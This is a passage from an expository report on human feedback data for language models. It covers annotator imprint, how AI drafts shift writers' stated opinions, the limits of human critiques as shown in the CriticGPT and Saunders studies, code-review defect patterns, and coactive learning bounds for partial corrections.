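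A developer can test for imprint by checking whether a program can identify who produced a text. *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (Geva, Goldberg and Berant, 2019) did this with three datasets of questions and sentences that crowdworkers had written to test language understanding. It reports three experiments with BERT, a language model. The first added the writer's identity to each example to see whether this helped BERT find the right answer. The second trained BERT to identify the five most productive writers from their text alone. The third tested BERT on examples from writers whose work was not in its training data.

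| Dataset | Writers | Accuracy without and with the writer's identity (%) | Score for recognising top writers (0 to 1) | Change in accuracy on small groups of unseen writers (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 84 | 52.2, 56.4 | 0.8 for the most productive | −23.3 to −12.4 |
| CommonsenseQA | 132 | 53.6, 55.3 | 0.76 to 0.91 | −9.5 to +6.5 |
| MNLI | 380 | 82.9, 84.5 | Below 0.5 | −4.6 to +2.5 |

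Giving the model the writer's identity improved its results on all three datasets, though the gain on CommonsenseQA could be due to chance. The writers' influence was weakest in MNLI, which has the most writers and about 400,000 examples. In OpenBookQA, one person wrote 24% of the questions, and the model did far worse on questions by people whose work was not in its training data.

To check whether new writers had simply written harder questions, Geva and colleagues moved 10% to 30% of a productive writer's examples into the training data and tested the model on the rest. On OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, accuracy quickly rose by 10 to 20 points for each of the top five writers. Such a small sample should have helped little if the examples were just difficult, so the model must have been learning how those people wrote. On MNLI, accuracy hardly changed.

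The same tests would work on corrections, with some adjustments. Most of a corrected text comes from the draft, so the program should see only the words the editor added or removed. The project should also assign drafts to editors at random. Otherwise, if one editor handles all the financial reports, the program may recognise that editor by subject rather than style.

Failure to recognise editors from their corrected texts is not always a good sign, because editors who barely change a draft leave it mostly in the model's style.

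### Opinions that editors add

There is little direct evidence that editors put their opinions into corrected texts. A good experiment would measure editors' views on a subject, give them all the same drafts and check whether the corrected texts differ with those views. The closest evidence comes from medicine and concerns professional opinions.

In *Editing with AI* (2025), doctors who revised machine-written answers to patients' questions made many small adjustments and 43 additions, often advice for the patient. They wanted replies to be direct, and one said that in person they would have given "a short 'no'". That preference involves both tone and a judgment about how much a patient needs to know.

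Clinicians disagree about some of what a reply to a patient should include. In *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, three clinicians each replied to the same 40 patient messages. Their replies covered broadly similar themes, with an average match of 0.62 out of 1, but the match was only 0.06 for contingency planning, which means telling patients what to do if they get worse. Some clinicians told the researchers that such plans burden patients more than they help. If a clinician with that view deletes the plan from a draft, the deletion looks the same in the data as the removal of a mistake. However, the three clinicians wrote their replies from scratch, so the study shows that their opinions differ, but not how often clinicians still act on such opinions when a draft anchors them.

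### Opinions that drafts supply

The evidence that drafts influence the opinions editors appear to hold is much stronger. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, came close to observing what people would write without seeing a draft. They asked 1,501 British adults to write a paragraph on each of three political proposals, giving their own view. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then wrote another paragraph from the person's own text, bullet points or numerical rating of the proposal, and the person had to edit it until it reflected their opinion.

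People changed only 23% of these drafts, and most changes were minor. About 10,000 readers then rated the writers' own text and the edited machine version without knowing which was which. On scales from 0 to 100, the writers came across as 4.5 points more extreme and 7.8 points more confident in the edited machine version than in their own. The comparison left out the 16% of cases in which people clearly preferred their own text.

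The shift was largest for people who were furthest from the models' style, as the λ model predicts. Those whose own paragraphs sounded unconfident gained 18.3 points of apparent confidence, while those who already sounded confident gained only 2.6. Chance may explain part of that contrast, since a paragraph that happens to get a low rating will tend to get a higher one next time. But the overall standard deviation of the writers' apparent confidence also fell, from 24.1 to 20.5.

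These results weaken the case for having editors write their own answer before they see the draft. Everyone in the experiment did so, and the drafts still changed how their opinions came across. Writing first might work better for facts, because a wrong figure would contradict the editor's notes, while a slightly stronger version of their own opinion would not. In a follow-up with 669 new writers, warnings that AI tends to make opinions seem more extreme did not reliably increase editing.

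The writers may have been right to accept the drafts. They preferred the machine version in 63% of cases, and in about half of those cases they said it expressed their opinion better. Yet most also said they would not want AI to make their views seem more extreme. A developer who treats an approved draft as an accurate record of the writer's opinion will overestimate how strongly people hold their views.

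Drafts can also change what people think. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post about whether social media is good for society. A third wrote unaided. The others saw suggestions from GPT-3, which the researchers had set up to argue either that social media is good or that it is bad. Independent judges labelled the opinion in each sentence.

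People with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as the unaided group to argue that social media is good, and those with the critical assistant were about twice as likely to argue that it is bad. The effect was largest among people who finished in under 160 seconds, but it was still about half as large among those who took four to six minutes, so haste explains only part of it. In a survey after the task, 45% of those who had used the favourable assistant said that social media is good for society, compared with 35% of the unaided group. Only 30% of the people whose own view the model contradicted noticed that its suggestions were unbalanced.

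This was a strong test because the researchers wanted the model to be as one-sided as possible. The assistant only suggested continuations of people's own sentences, and people wrote 63% of their sentences without its help. An annotator who corrects complete answers reads far more of the model's text. If reading it shifts their views even slightly, the shift could carry over into their corrections of other drafts. However, the survey came straight after the task, so it did not measure how long the effect lasts.

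An AI assistant can influence what people write without taking sides. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2024), 60 Indians and 58 Americans wrote in English about their favourite food, public figure and festival, and wrote an email asking their boss for two weeks' leave. Just over half saw short suggestions from GPT-4o as they typed. The suggestions tended to favour Western answers, such as pizza for the food and Christmas for the festival.

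With suggestions, the average similarity between Indian and American texts rose from 0.48 to 0.54. A program that guessed the writer's country was right 90.6% of the time for unaided texts and 83.5% of the time for assisted ones. For the emails, which mention no food or festivals, its accuracy fell from 82.9% to 60%, barely better than always guessing "India", which would have been right for about 55% of the assisted writers. The Indian texts also moved further towards unaided American writing than the American texts did towards unaided Indian writing. Indian participants accepted more suggestions but also revised them slightly more often, so their editing was not enough to restore their own style.

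A model's draft may make opinions more neutral rather than more extreme. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to write about whether money leads to happiness. Heavy use of a language model was associated with a nearly 70% increase in essays that took no side. Participants chose how much to use the model, so those with no firm view may have relied on it more. The task also differed from that of Röttger and colleagues, who gave the models a person's position to express. Abdulhai and colleagues let people ask an open question, which a model may well answer with a balanced overview. In both studies, the opinion in the finished text moved towards that of the draft.

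### When the editor's style is what the model should learn

Imprint is a problem if a developer mistakes one person's taste for everyone's. If the system serves only that person, their taste is exactly what it needs to learn. (Jeong and colleagues draw a similar line between global and personal edits to clinical notes.)

*Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (Gao, Taymanov and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that does this without retraining the model. After each substantial edit, a language model writes a short description of the preference that would explain it, such as "bullet points, brief". The system stores the description with the document. When a new document arrives, the system finds the five most similar earlier ones, merges their descriptions into one and adds it to the prompt.

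Gao and colleagues tested the system on 200 documents per task, with GPT-4 simulating a user who wanted a different style for each kind of document. The system reduced total edit distance by 31% for summaries and 73% for emails, compared with a system that learned nothing. A model given the preferences from the start would have reduced it by 86% and 94%.

Preferences learned from one kind of document could make summaries of another kind worse. When the researchers learned a single description of preferences for all the summaries, the simulated user had to edit 20% to 35% more than with no learning. This user wanted news articles turned into children's stories and Wikipedia pages turned into bullet points, so a description that combined the two preferences didn't fit either kind of document. Pooling edits from people with different tastes could cause the same problem.

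A simulated user is also easier to learn from than a real one. GPT-4 followed a fixed list of preferences, and the system did not have to separate taste from factual corrections or from faults an editor was too tired to fix. The study's only human editors were three people who revised 20 outputs according to preferences the researchers gave them.

*How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* tested models adapted to eight themes that clinicians' replies to patients have in common, such as empathy and questions about symptoms. It did not test adaptation to individual clinicians, although according to Dartmouth's article on the paper, *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients*, adapting AI to how individual physicians communicate can improve accuracy by 33% and cut editing by 26%. The 33% is the gain over models without adaptation, and it started from a low base. With the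 best method, the average score of three small models for matching the content of a clinician's reply rose from 0.10 to 0.14 on one set of messages and from 0.16 to 0.20 on another.

The 26% figure comes from the same kind of automatic matching, not from watching clinicians edit. The best system scored 0.26, which the researchers interpret as a 26% saving compared with having no draft. Claude 4.5 Sonnet scored 0.25 without adaptation, so adaptation accounts for hardly any of that saving.

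The paper makes a good argument for systems that adapt to individual clinicians. When the researchers treated one clinician's reply as a draft for another clinician, it scored only 0.24. The best models therefore already match a given clinician about as well as a colleague does, and a system that treats all clinicians alike may have little room to improve. The researchers recommend this kind of adaptation as the next step.

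### Ways to limit imprint

For a model that serves everyone, the obvious remedy is to have several people edit each draft and keep only the changes that more than one of them makes. If three editors work independently and the project keeps any change that at least two of them make, a change that a share p of all editors would make is kept with probability 3p² − 2p³. A change that 90% of editors would make is kept 97% of the time, and one that only 10% would make is kept 3% of the time.

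The rule also discards good corrections. If only 30% of editors notice that a figure is wrong, the correction survives 22% of the time, the same rate as a stylistic change that appeals to 30% of editors. Counting votes therefore suits matters of taste but not substantive errors, so someone should check the source when a single editor changes a fact.

A style guide makes editors more alike by replacing their personal styles with a declared house style. The model will still learn a style, but one that the developer chose and can describe. Guides are less useful against opinion, because few can cover in advance judgments such as how worrying a 12% fall in sales is. Under the *HelpSteer3* rule, editors make only the changes that commenters asked for. This limits what an editor can add, but the commenters' opinions can still enter the text.

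Projects should also record who made each edit, under a code if privacy requires it. A change that one editor makes in every text, and nobody else makes, is probably that editor's habit. Without this record, a developer can't find such patterns or follow the advice of Geva and colleagues to test a model on work by people who contributed nothing to its training.

Replacing human editors with a language model would remove the differences between editors, but the model's own tendencies would affect the text more. Abdulhai and colleagues compared how 86 students revised their own essays on self-driving cars with how models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic revised the same essays using the same expert feedback. The students made small changes that moved the essays in different directions. The models made larger changes, even when the prompt asked for minimal edits, and all three moved the essays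 in the same direction, so a vote among them would not have removed the style they shared.

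## What written critiques mention and what they leave out

A developer who wants neither an editor's phrasing nor a model's can ask people to describe what is wrong with a draft instead of rewriting it. Critics don't write a corrected version, so they can't carry the draft's wording into one. For example, a critic who writes "Sales fell 12%; the summary has them rising" records the error without approving any of the draft's wording.

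But critics still work through the sentences in the draft. A critic who would have left the finance chief out of their own summary probably won't mention the sentence about the finance chief, because it is true. Few describe the quite different summary they would have written.

### Faults that are easier to state than to fix

Large faults are quicker to describe in a critique than to fix in an edit. The bad argument for closing small stores would take an editor 15 minutes to fix, but a critic could write "Sales fell just as much in the large stores, so this doesn't follow" in one minute. Sommers's students could at least have written down their sense that something larger was wrong. Critiques save no time on small faults, since typing "opened" over "made the opening of" is as quick as describing the change. Critiques should therefore mention more of the large faults that people notice, and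 fewer of the small ones, than edits fix. None of the studies below tested this prediction by having the same people edit and critique the same drafts.

A critic can also stop at the first fault they notice. Suppose the whole critique of the retailer's summary is "'Is going to be continuing to' should just be 'will'." This is correct, specific and easy to act on, but following it improves only the wording and leaves the false rise in sales. The draft has four faults, the three clumsy phrases and the wrong sales figure. The critique identifies one of them and makes no unjustified complaints, so it has 25% recall and 100% precision. Recall would be the same if it had mentioned only the sales figure.

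In *Help Me Write a Story*, Rashkin, Clark and colleagues (2025) damaged short stories by deleting a sentence, swapping two sentences or translating the text into another language and back, then asked eight language models for feedback. Human judges found most of the suggestions correct and specific, but the models often commented on minor issues and missed the biggest one. The models are several generations old, and people may give feedback differently, but the result shows why the accuracy of critiques is a poor measure of their usefulness.

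### What people find without help

The 2022 experiment by Saunders and colleagues measured how much human critics miss. Its models are now outdated, but the results for people working alone are still informative. Labelers read a summary of one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting, and wrote as many different critiques as they could. They had no time limit and were supposed to take long enough to cover every possible critique at least 90% of the time. Half also saw up to eight critiques written by a model, which they could use or ignore.

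In some of the summaries, another labeler had planted a flaw and tried to make it hard to detect. That labeler later judged whether the critics had found the flaw and whether their other critiques were valid.

| | Working alone | With model-written critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Model-written summaries that received any critique | 54% | 78% |
| Average rating of those summaries (1 to 7) | 5.6 | 4.9 |
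| Planted flaws found | 27% | 45% |
| Critiques of planted summaries judged valid | 73% | 71% |

Unaided critics had nothing to say about 46% of the model's summaries. Across all the summaries, critics with help found something to criticise in about 50% more of them than unaided critics did. Saunders and colleagues acknowledge that some of the additional critiques were nit-picking. The planted flaws are better evidence that critics overlook real problems, because these flaws were known to exist, and unaided critics missed nearly three quarters of them. The instructions may have contributed to these omissions, since they also told critics to read only as much of the source text as they needed.

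Help increased critiques of missing content more than any other kind, which fits the earlier evidence that omissions are hard to notice.

Model assistance also brought back anchoring in another form, since a critique that starts from a model's suggestions is itself a corrected draft. Critics edited only 15% of the model-written critiques they used. With assistance, the total number of critiques rose by about half, but critics took about as many from the model as unassisted people wrote in total. They therefore wrote only about half as many of their own. The model may already have covered the faults they would have found, or they may have searched less.

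### Bugs that experienced programmers missed

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) repeated the comparison with computer code. They trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that comments on quoted passages of an answer. To get errors whose locations they knew, they paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and to check that a critic model missed each bug in at least one of three attempts.

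Other contractors, with a median of five years' Python experience, then reviewed the code. They could run it and took a median of about 50 minutes per answer, but both CriticGPT and an ordinary version of ChatGPT caught far more of the inserted bugs than the contractors did. McAleese and colleagues read the human critiques and concluded that people caught fewer bugs mainly because they made fewer comments. The second reason was gaps in their knowledge, for instance of particular software libraries, and the third was the difficulty of the bugs.

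A second set of bugs came from ordinary feedback work, in which contractors had already given ChatGPT's code a low score and pointed out a clear problem. These bugs were easier to find and less severe than the inserted ones, partly because of the effort that went into hiding the inserted bugs. But the difference also illustrates a general problem with critique data, which overrepresents errors that are easy to see because it is made up of errors that people have pointed out.

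The researchers also ran CriticGPT on mostly non-code answers that a contractor had rated "flawless". When it reported a problem, a second contractor reviewed the answer with the critique, and in 24% of these cases agreed that the problem substantially lowered the rating. Without critiques, second contractors gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the 24% covers only answers in which CriticGPT had reported a problem. Some contractors may also have believed false reports. According to OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), hallucinated problems sometimes led its trainers into mistakes. Still, a second reader without help will rarely overturn the first one's approval, and some of that agreement may come from both readers missing the same problems.

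### Missed bugs or nitpicks

A critic who lists more problems catches more bugs but also makes more unfounded or petty complaints. This is the same trade as lowering the threshold k in signal detection. McAleese and colleagues could adjust it directly. For each answer they generated 28 candidate critiques and chose the one with the highest value of

s + b × n,

where s is a reward model's score for the critique, n is the number of passages it comments on, and b is a bonus for length. A larger b selects longer critiques, which are more comprehensive but contain more nitpicks and imaginary bugs.

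On the bugs from ordinary feedback work, unaided contractors wrote the least comprehensive critiques but made the fewest false or petty complaints. Contractors who started from CriticGPT's critique were about as comprehensive as CriticGPT alone and made fewer such complaints than it did. They kept or deleted its comments more often than they reworded them or added their own, so they helped mainly by removing bad comments. This raises precision, but only new comments can catch a bug that the model missed.

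In blind comparisons with unaided human critiques, other contractors preferred these joint critiques 60% of the time and CriticGPT's own critiques 63% of the time. In a harder test, contractors had 20 minutes to decide which of two solutions to a programming competition problem was correct. Model-written critiques didn't help significantly, because the critic couldn't find the bugs either.

McAleese and colleagues did not know which balance of precision and recall produces the best training data. In a later account of the code reviewer trained as part of gpt-5-codex, OpenAI puts precision first for usability, and reports that letting the reviewer see the whole codebase and run code improved both. Precision makes sense for engineers, who will ignore a reviewer that keeps raising false alarms. A project that collects critiques for training may prefer recall, because it can discard nitpicks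 later but can't recover a bug that nobody mentioned.

### What code reviewers comment on

In *What Types of Defects Are Really Discovered in Code Reviews?*, Mäntylä and Lassenius (2009) studied nine code reviews at a software company and 23 by university students. They separated functional defects, which can make a program fail, from "evolvability" defects, which make code harder to understand or change. Excluding false alarms, evolvability defects made up 77% of the company's findings and 85% of the students'.

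*Modern Code Reviews in Open-source Projects* classified more than 1,400 changes made during review in two projects and also found the same ratio of about three to one. At Microsoft, Bacchelli and Bird found that developers reviewed code mainly to find defects, but that the reviews were less about defects than expected.

The ratio of evolvability to functional defects in reviews depends on both how many of each the code contains and how often reviewers catch them, so the ratio alone does not establish that critics prefer easy targets. Suppose reviewers report 75 evolvability defects and 25 functional ones. If they caught half of each kind, the code contained 150 evolvability defects and 50 functional ones. If they caught 75% of the evolvability defects and 25% of the functional ones, it contained 100 of each. Researchers could distinguish these cases only by planting bugs or tracking later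 failures.

The programmers had also removed some functional defects by testing their code before the review. Nobody tests a chatbot's answer before an annotator sees it, so the three-to-one ratio probably doesn't apply there.

Evolvability defects are not all trivial. Of these defects, 55% at the company and 44% among the students concerned the code's structure, and only about a tenth concerned layout, such as indentation and blank lines. Mäntylä and Lassenius cite an experiment in which programmers took 28% longer to add features to a poorly structured program than to an equivalent well-structured one. Finding a better structure can require more thought than finding a bug. The closest equivalent in a chatbot's answer may be a muddled explanation, which is worth a comment even if every statement in it is true.

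The students' results suggest some selection in what they reported. Their optional checklist had 22 items about functional defects and 12 about evolvability, and 60% said they had used it, but they reported mostly evolvability defects.

### What silence means

A critic may not mention a sentence because they checked it and found it correct, read it without checking it, found a fault too small to mention, or ran out of space under a length limit like that of *HelpSteer3*. An unchanged sentence in an edited text is also ambiguous, but less so, because an editor returns the whole text as finished, while a critic only has to mention some of its faults.

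How much silence tells a developer depends on how many errors the critic mentions. Let p be the share of claims in a draft that are wrong and m the share of wrong claims that the critic mentions. If the critic never objects to a correct claim, the probability that an unmentioned claim is wrong is

p(1 − m) / (1 − pm).

Suppose that 10% of claims are wrong. If a critic mentions 27% of the wrong claims, the rate at which unaided people found the planted flaws, a claim the critic doesn't mention still has a 7.5% chance of being wrong. If the critic mentions 90% of them, that chance falls to 1.1%. A developer who treats every unmentioned sentence as approved is therefore safe only with the second critic.

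Asking for explicit approval does not solve the problem. Rashkin and colleagues told their models to write "The text is perfect as-is" if they saw nothing wrong. A quarter of the stories were undamaged, so a model that gave this verdict at random would be right 25% of the time. GPT-3.5 was right in 29% of the cases where it gave the verdict, GPT-4 in 40%, and the best model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, in 52%. Some of the damaged stories may still have read well. People's approvals are also unreliable, as the "flawless" ratings and Berzak and colleagues' approval markers showed.

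Asking critics what they checked would be more informative. A critic could mark each paragraph as "compared with the source", "read only" or "not read", and copy out the line of the report that supports each figure. If a critic marked a paragraph "read only" and didn't comment on it, the lack of comment would be only weak evidence that the paragraph is correct. None of these studies tried this, and it would slow critics down.

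### How one comment affects the next critic

Many projects collect several critiques of each draft and must decide whether critics may see each other's comments. Spadini, Calikli and Bacchelli (2020), in *Primers or Reminders?*, tested how seeing an earlier comment affected 85 developers, most of them professional programmers. Each developer reviewed one of two pieces of code. Each piece had three bugs, two of one type and one of another. Half of the developers saw a comment, supposedly by an earlier reviewer, that pointed out one of the two bugs of the same type.

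The comment on the first piece of code was about a missing value that could crash the program, which reviewers seldom check for, while the comment on the second was about a logic error, which they usually look for.

| Subject of the comment | Found the matching bug, with and without the comment | Found the other type of bug, with and without the comment |
|---|---|---|
| Missing value | 62% and 12% | 67% and 82% |
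| Faulty logic | 45% and 32% | 59% and 64% |

Only the first difference, between 62% and 12%, is statistically significant. Spadini and colleagues conclude that comments remind reviewers of bugs they would otherwise overlook and don't distract them from other bugs.

The experiment gives strong evidence that a comment reminds reviewers to look for the same type of bug, but only weak evidence that it doesn't distract them from other types. Reviewers who saw a comment found the other type of bug less often in both cases, and the groups had only 17 to 25 people. If 82% of reviewers find a bug without a comment, the results for the first piece of code are compatible with anywhere from 30% to 90% finding it with one. The reviewers were also told to ignore design and maintainability, so the experiment can't show whether a comment about style would draw attention away from bugs.

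A cautious project could have critics write their comments separately, then show them each other's and ask for additions. Their initial judgments stay independent, which a developer needs to estimate how many errors everyone missed. Reading the other comments can then remind critics of problems they left out.

### Taste stated as a rule

A written critique can apply a personal preference more widely than an edit would. An editor who prefers "12 per cent" to "12%" changes the figure where it appears, but a critic with the same preference may write "Spell out percentages", which applies to every percentage in the text and reads like a general rule.

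Reviewers also judge by the rules of their own workplace. The company that Mäntylä and Lassenius studied believed that well-chosen names should make most code comments unnecessary, so its reviewers objected more to poor names, while the students objected more to missing or incorrect code comments. Someone who had only the reviews might mistake the company's policy for a fact about good code.

People also disagree about which critiques are good. In the Saunders study, labelers comparing two critiques agreed about 75% of the time, compared with about 50% by chance. Contractors at OpenAI also often disagreed, but they agreed more when they could judge the critiques against a description of a known bug.

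One clear advantage of critiques is that they can include reasons. If a clinician comments that contingency plans burden patients, the developer learns of an opinion that a deletion alone would hide, and can compare it with other clinicians' views or leave it out.

### From comment to revision

If the aim is a better text, a person or model has to read the draft and revise it using the critique. Even though the critic avoided anchoring, the draft can then anchor the reviser, as in the Minecraft example, where most of the draft's wording survived.

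Revision can also lose or distort the criticism. If a summary says sales rose 12% when they fell 12%, the critique "The sales figure is wrong" identifies the error, but a reviser without the original report might change only the number and leave sales rising. "Sales fell 12%" is much harder to misapply. Faults spread over a whole text are difficult to convey at all. OpenAI notes that its work on CriticGPT concentrated on errors that a critic can point out in one place. A summary can be too rosy overall even though each sentence is accurate, and a critic can't point to one place where it goes wrong.

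According to *Modern Code Reviews in Open-source Projects*, programmers discarded 7% to 35% of review comments, and 10% to 22% of the changes they made during review did not respond to an explicit comment. Some of the discarded comments were no doubt wrong, but a developer still needs both the comments and the final code to see all the criticism and improvements.

Models may not need a critique to improve a draft. Saunders and colleagues compared revisions a model made with and without its own critique. Critiques appeared to help only when the model wrote several and used the one it rated most helpful. Writing eight revisions without a critique and picking the best seemed to work at least as well. The study tested 2022 models criticising themselves, so it provides little evidence about human critiques that contain facts the model lacks.

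In Cen and colleagues' video caption project, repeated rounds of critique can catch comments that the model ignored or misunderstood, but not errors that the annotator never noticed.

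## What learning theory says about partial corrections

A corrected text that still has faults can be useful for training because it is usually better than the draft. Learning theorists have studied how much a system can learn from such improvements and when they are enough for it to learn to produce the best outputs.

### Learning from something slightly better

In *Online Structured Prediction via Coactive Learning*, Shivaswamy and Joachims (2012) describe a system and a user who interact in rounds. Each round, the system receives a request x and presents an output y, and the user returns a somewhat better output y'. For example, the user might fix parts of a machine translation, or click on the second and fourth results of a web search, which suggests that those belong at the top. The user never gives a score and does not have to find the best possible output, y_best.

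The utility U(x, y), which the system cannot observe, measures how good an output is for the user. The regret in a round is U(x, y_best) − U(x, y), the amount by which the system's output falls short of the best one. The goal is a low average regret over T rounds.

How fast it gets there depends on how much the user improves each output. Feedback is α-informative if

U(x, y') − U(x, y) ≥ α[U(x, y_best) − U(x, y)] − ξ,

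where α is above 0 and at most 1. It is the share of the possible improvement that the user achieves, much as λ is the share of the distance to the unanchored answer. The slack, ξ, is the amount by which a particular edit falls short of that share.

Suppose the retailer's summary would score 100 points without its faults, each of the three clumsy phrases lowers its score by 5, and the false claim that sales rose lowers it by 45. The draft then scores 40. The hurried editor raises it to 55, gaining 15 of the possible 60 points, so α = 0.25 with no slack. The careful editor gains all 60, so α = 1.

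Shivaswamy and Joachims tested whether real behaviour improves outputs in this way, using data from 16 students who had searched with Google. They moved the results each student clicked to the top of the list and used other people's judgments of relevance to compare the new order with the original. The new order was better in about 60% of cases and worse in about 10%, and in most of the others nothing had changed. The clicks were also reliable when the researchers had deliberately worsened the original order. But a relevant search result is easier to recognise than a false sentence in a fluent summary.

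### The preference perceptron

The simplest algorithm for this setting, the preference perceptron, describes each output by a list of numerical features, φ(x, y). It assumes that the user's utility is a weighted sum of these features, with unknown weights w*, and learns its own weights w as follows:

1. Set all the weights to zero.
2. For each request, present the output with the highest weighted sum under the current weights.
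3. Receive the user's improved output, y'.
4. Add the features of y' to the weights, subtract the features of y, and go back to step 2.

Suppose the only features are the numbers of clumsy phrases and wrong figures. The draft of the retailer's summary has features (3, 1) and the hurried editor's version has (0, 1), so the update is (−3, 0). The system learns to avoid clumsy phrases but learns nothing about wrong figures, because a fault that appears in both texts cancels out. The careful editor's version has features (0, 0), which gives an update of (−3, −1).

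Shivaswamy and Joachims prove that

average regret ≤ (mean slack)/α + 2R‖w*‖/(α√T),

where R is an upper limit on the length of the feature vectors and ‖w*‖ is the length of the vector of true weights.

The proof puts an upper and a lower limit on the total utility gained from the users' edits. The system always presents the output that its current weights favour, so y' never scores higher than y under those weights. Each update therefore adds at most 4R² to the squared length of w, and after T rounds w is at most 2R√T long. Each update raises the dot product w·w* by the utility that the edit gained. Since the dot product of two vectors cannot exceed the product of their lengths, the total gain is at most 2R√T‖w*‖. By the definition of α-informative feedback, the total gain is at least α times the total regret, minus the total slack. Combining the two limits and dividing by αT gives the bound.

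No algorithm can do better than 1/√T in general, even if every correction is perfect.

### Small improvements, missed errors and harmful edits

Smaller improvements increase the second term of the bound. On a 100-point scale, 2R‖w*‖ must be at least 100. If it is exactly 100 and α = 0.5, the term falls to 2 points after 10,000 rounds. With α = 0.1, it is still 10 points after 10,000 rounds and takes 250,000 to reach 2. Halving α quadruples the number of rounds needed to reach a given value, but the term still falls towards zero.

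The penalty was milder in an experiment on search rankings. Simulated users who had to achieve at least a tenth of the possible improvement left the system with more regret than users who achieved all of it, but far less than ten times as much. The users with the lower requirement often improved the ranking by more than the minimum.

Missed errors affect the first term, which doesn't shrink with time. Suppose the system has learned to avoid clumsy phrases, and the only fault left in a draft is a wrong sales figure worth 45 points. The hurried editor returns the draft unchanged. The gain is zero, so the slack is 45α, and dividing it by α gives 45, whatever the value of α. If one draft in ten contains such an error, the first term is 4.5 points after any number of rounds. The hurried editor's feedback met the condition with α = 0.25 at first, but it stops being informative once the system has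 learned everything this editor corrects. The bound is only an upper limit on regret, but the error can persist because the perceptron's weight on wrong figures never moves from zero.

Harmful edits can be worse. If an editor tries to improve a perfect draft and makes it 10 points worse, the slack is 10, and dividing by an α of 0.25 raises it to 40. One such edit in 20 adds 2 points to the bound. With an α of 1 it would add only half a point, so harmful edits matter most when the other edits achieve little.

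Chance lapses do less damage than systematic ones. In *Coactive Learning*, their longer account, Shivaswamy and Joachims (2015) let the slack be negative when an edit gains more than expected, so good edits can make up for bad ones. A similar bound holds for expected regret if users meet the condition only on average. Suppose editors catch 30% of wrong sales figures, at random. On average they gain 13.5 of the 45 points, so α = 0.3 with no slack, and the system slowly learns to get the figures right. The greenhouse gas workers caught about the same share of the figures that broke a definition, which would be enough in principle if they didn't spoil correct figures too often. For a developer with plenty of data, having some editors catch each kind of error therefore matters more than having most of them catch it.

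*Learning from partial correction* (2017) also lets the expert decide what to fix. In the paper's example, a learner arranges animals in a tree, and the expert might point out only that dolphins and whales belong in a cluster without zebras. The expert's choice means the corrections are not a random sample, but the paper still proves limits on the learned model's errors. However, it assumes that the expert fixes something whenever the answer is wrong, and people who correct fluent text often don't.

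### The same bound for language models

A weighted sum of features is a poor description of what makes a text good. Tucker, Brantley and colleagues (2024), in *Coactive Learning for Large Language Models using Implicit User Feedback*, extend the result to any method that learns from pairs of texts to predict which is better. The second term becomes the method's average loss on those pairs, divided by α. The first term stays the same, so a more powerful model does not remove the effect of errors that editors consistently miss.

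In the experiments, another language model did the editing. In one test, it rewrote only the last five or ten tokens of each summary, and the model that learned from these edits still improved. In a smaller experiment with film reviews, learning continued even when about 40% of the supposedly improved texts were worse than the drafts.

This is encouraging evidence about small and noisy edits, but the noise was mild. To produce a harmful edit, the researchers chose the best available text that was worse than the draft, which kept the slack small. The simulated editor's preferences also defined which texts were good, so the experiments could not include a serious fault that the editor was unable to recognise.

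### What the editor was choosing between

Coactive learning assumes only that y' tends to be better than y. A system can learn more from an edit if it knows what else the editor could have written. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat every kind of feedback to a robot as a choice from a set of options C. The person usually picks a good option but sometimes makes a mistake:

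P(c | r, C) = exp(β r(c)) / Σ exp(β r(c')),

where r(c) is the reward of option c, the sum runs over all the options c' in C, and a higher β means a more reliable person.

In a comparison, the options are the two behaviours the person sees. In a demonstration, they are all the behaviours the person could have shown. In a correction, they are the ways of adjusting what the robot was already doing, such as pushing its arm to one side. The options matter because the person's choice is evidence against the ones they passed over. In one of the paper's examples, a robot crosses a room with a rug. A demonstration is evidence that the person wants the robot to avoid the rug and reach the goal, but a correction is evidence only about the rug, because every possible correction still ends at the goal.

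An edit is likewise a choice among texts near the draft. Anchoring keeps distant texts from coming to mind, effort makes them unattractive, and an editor who hasn't noticed an error doesn't consider the versions without it. The next example shows what happens if a learner ignores this and assumes that the editor considered every possible text. The learner wants to know whether the editor of the retailer's summary likes brevity or detail, and starts out thinking that each is equally likely. It assumes these rewards, with β = 1:

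| Text | Reward if the editor likes brevity | Reward if the editor likes detail |
|---|---|---|
| Draft, 83 words | 0 | 0 |
| Smoother version, 70 words | 1 | 1 |
| Full rewrite, 50 words | 2 | 0 |

The editor returns the 70-word version. If the only options were the draft and this version, the probability of that choice is 73% for both kinds of editor, so the choice is no evidence of which kind this is. If the learner's model wrongly includes the rewrite as an option, the probabilities are 24% for an editor who likes brevity and 58% for one who likes detail. The learner's estimate of the probability that the editor likes detail is then 70%. More data makes this kind of mistake worse. After ten such edits, the estimate is above 99.9%, although the editor may simply not have wanted to rewrite the text.

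If an editor misses that "rose" should be "fell", a learner that assumes the editor considered both words will conclude that the editor prefers the false one. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) illustrates the problem with a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy packaging keeps them from noticing a cheaper one. A robot that thinks the shopper saw both packets concludes that they like flashy packaging and high prices.

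Freedman and colleagues measured the harm in simulated worlds where a robot had to cross a grid containing lava. They compared how well the robot did after learning with the right set of options and with a wrong one. Average losses were:

- 0.23 when the robot's assumed set contained everything the person had considered, plus a better option that the person had not.
- 2.06 when the robot's set contained such an option but also lacked some that the person had considered.
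- 0.04 when the robot's set was too small but included the best option.

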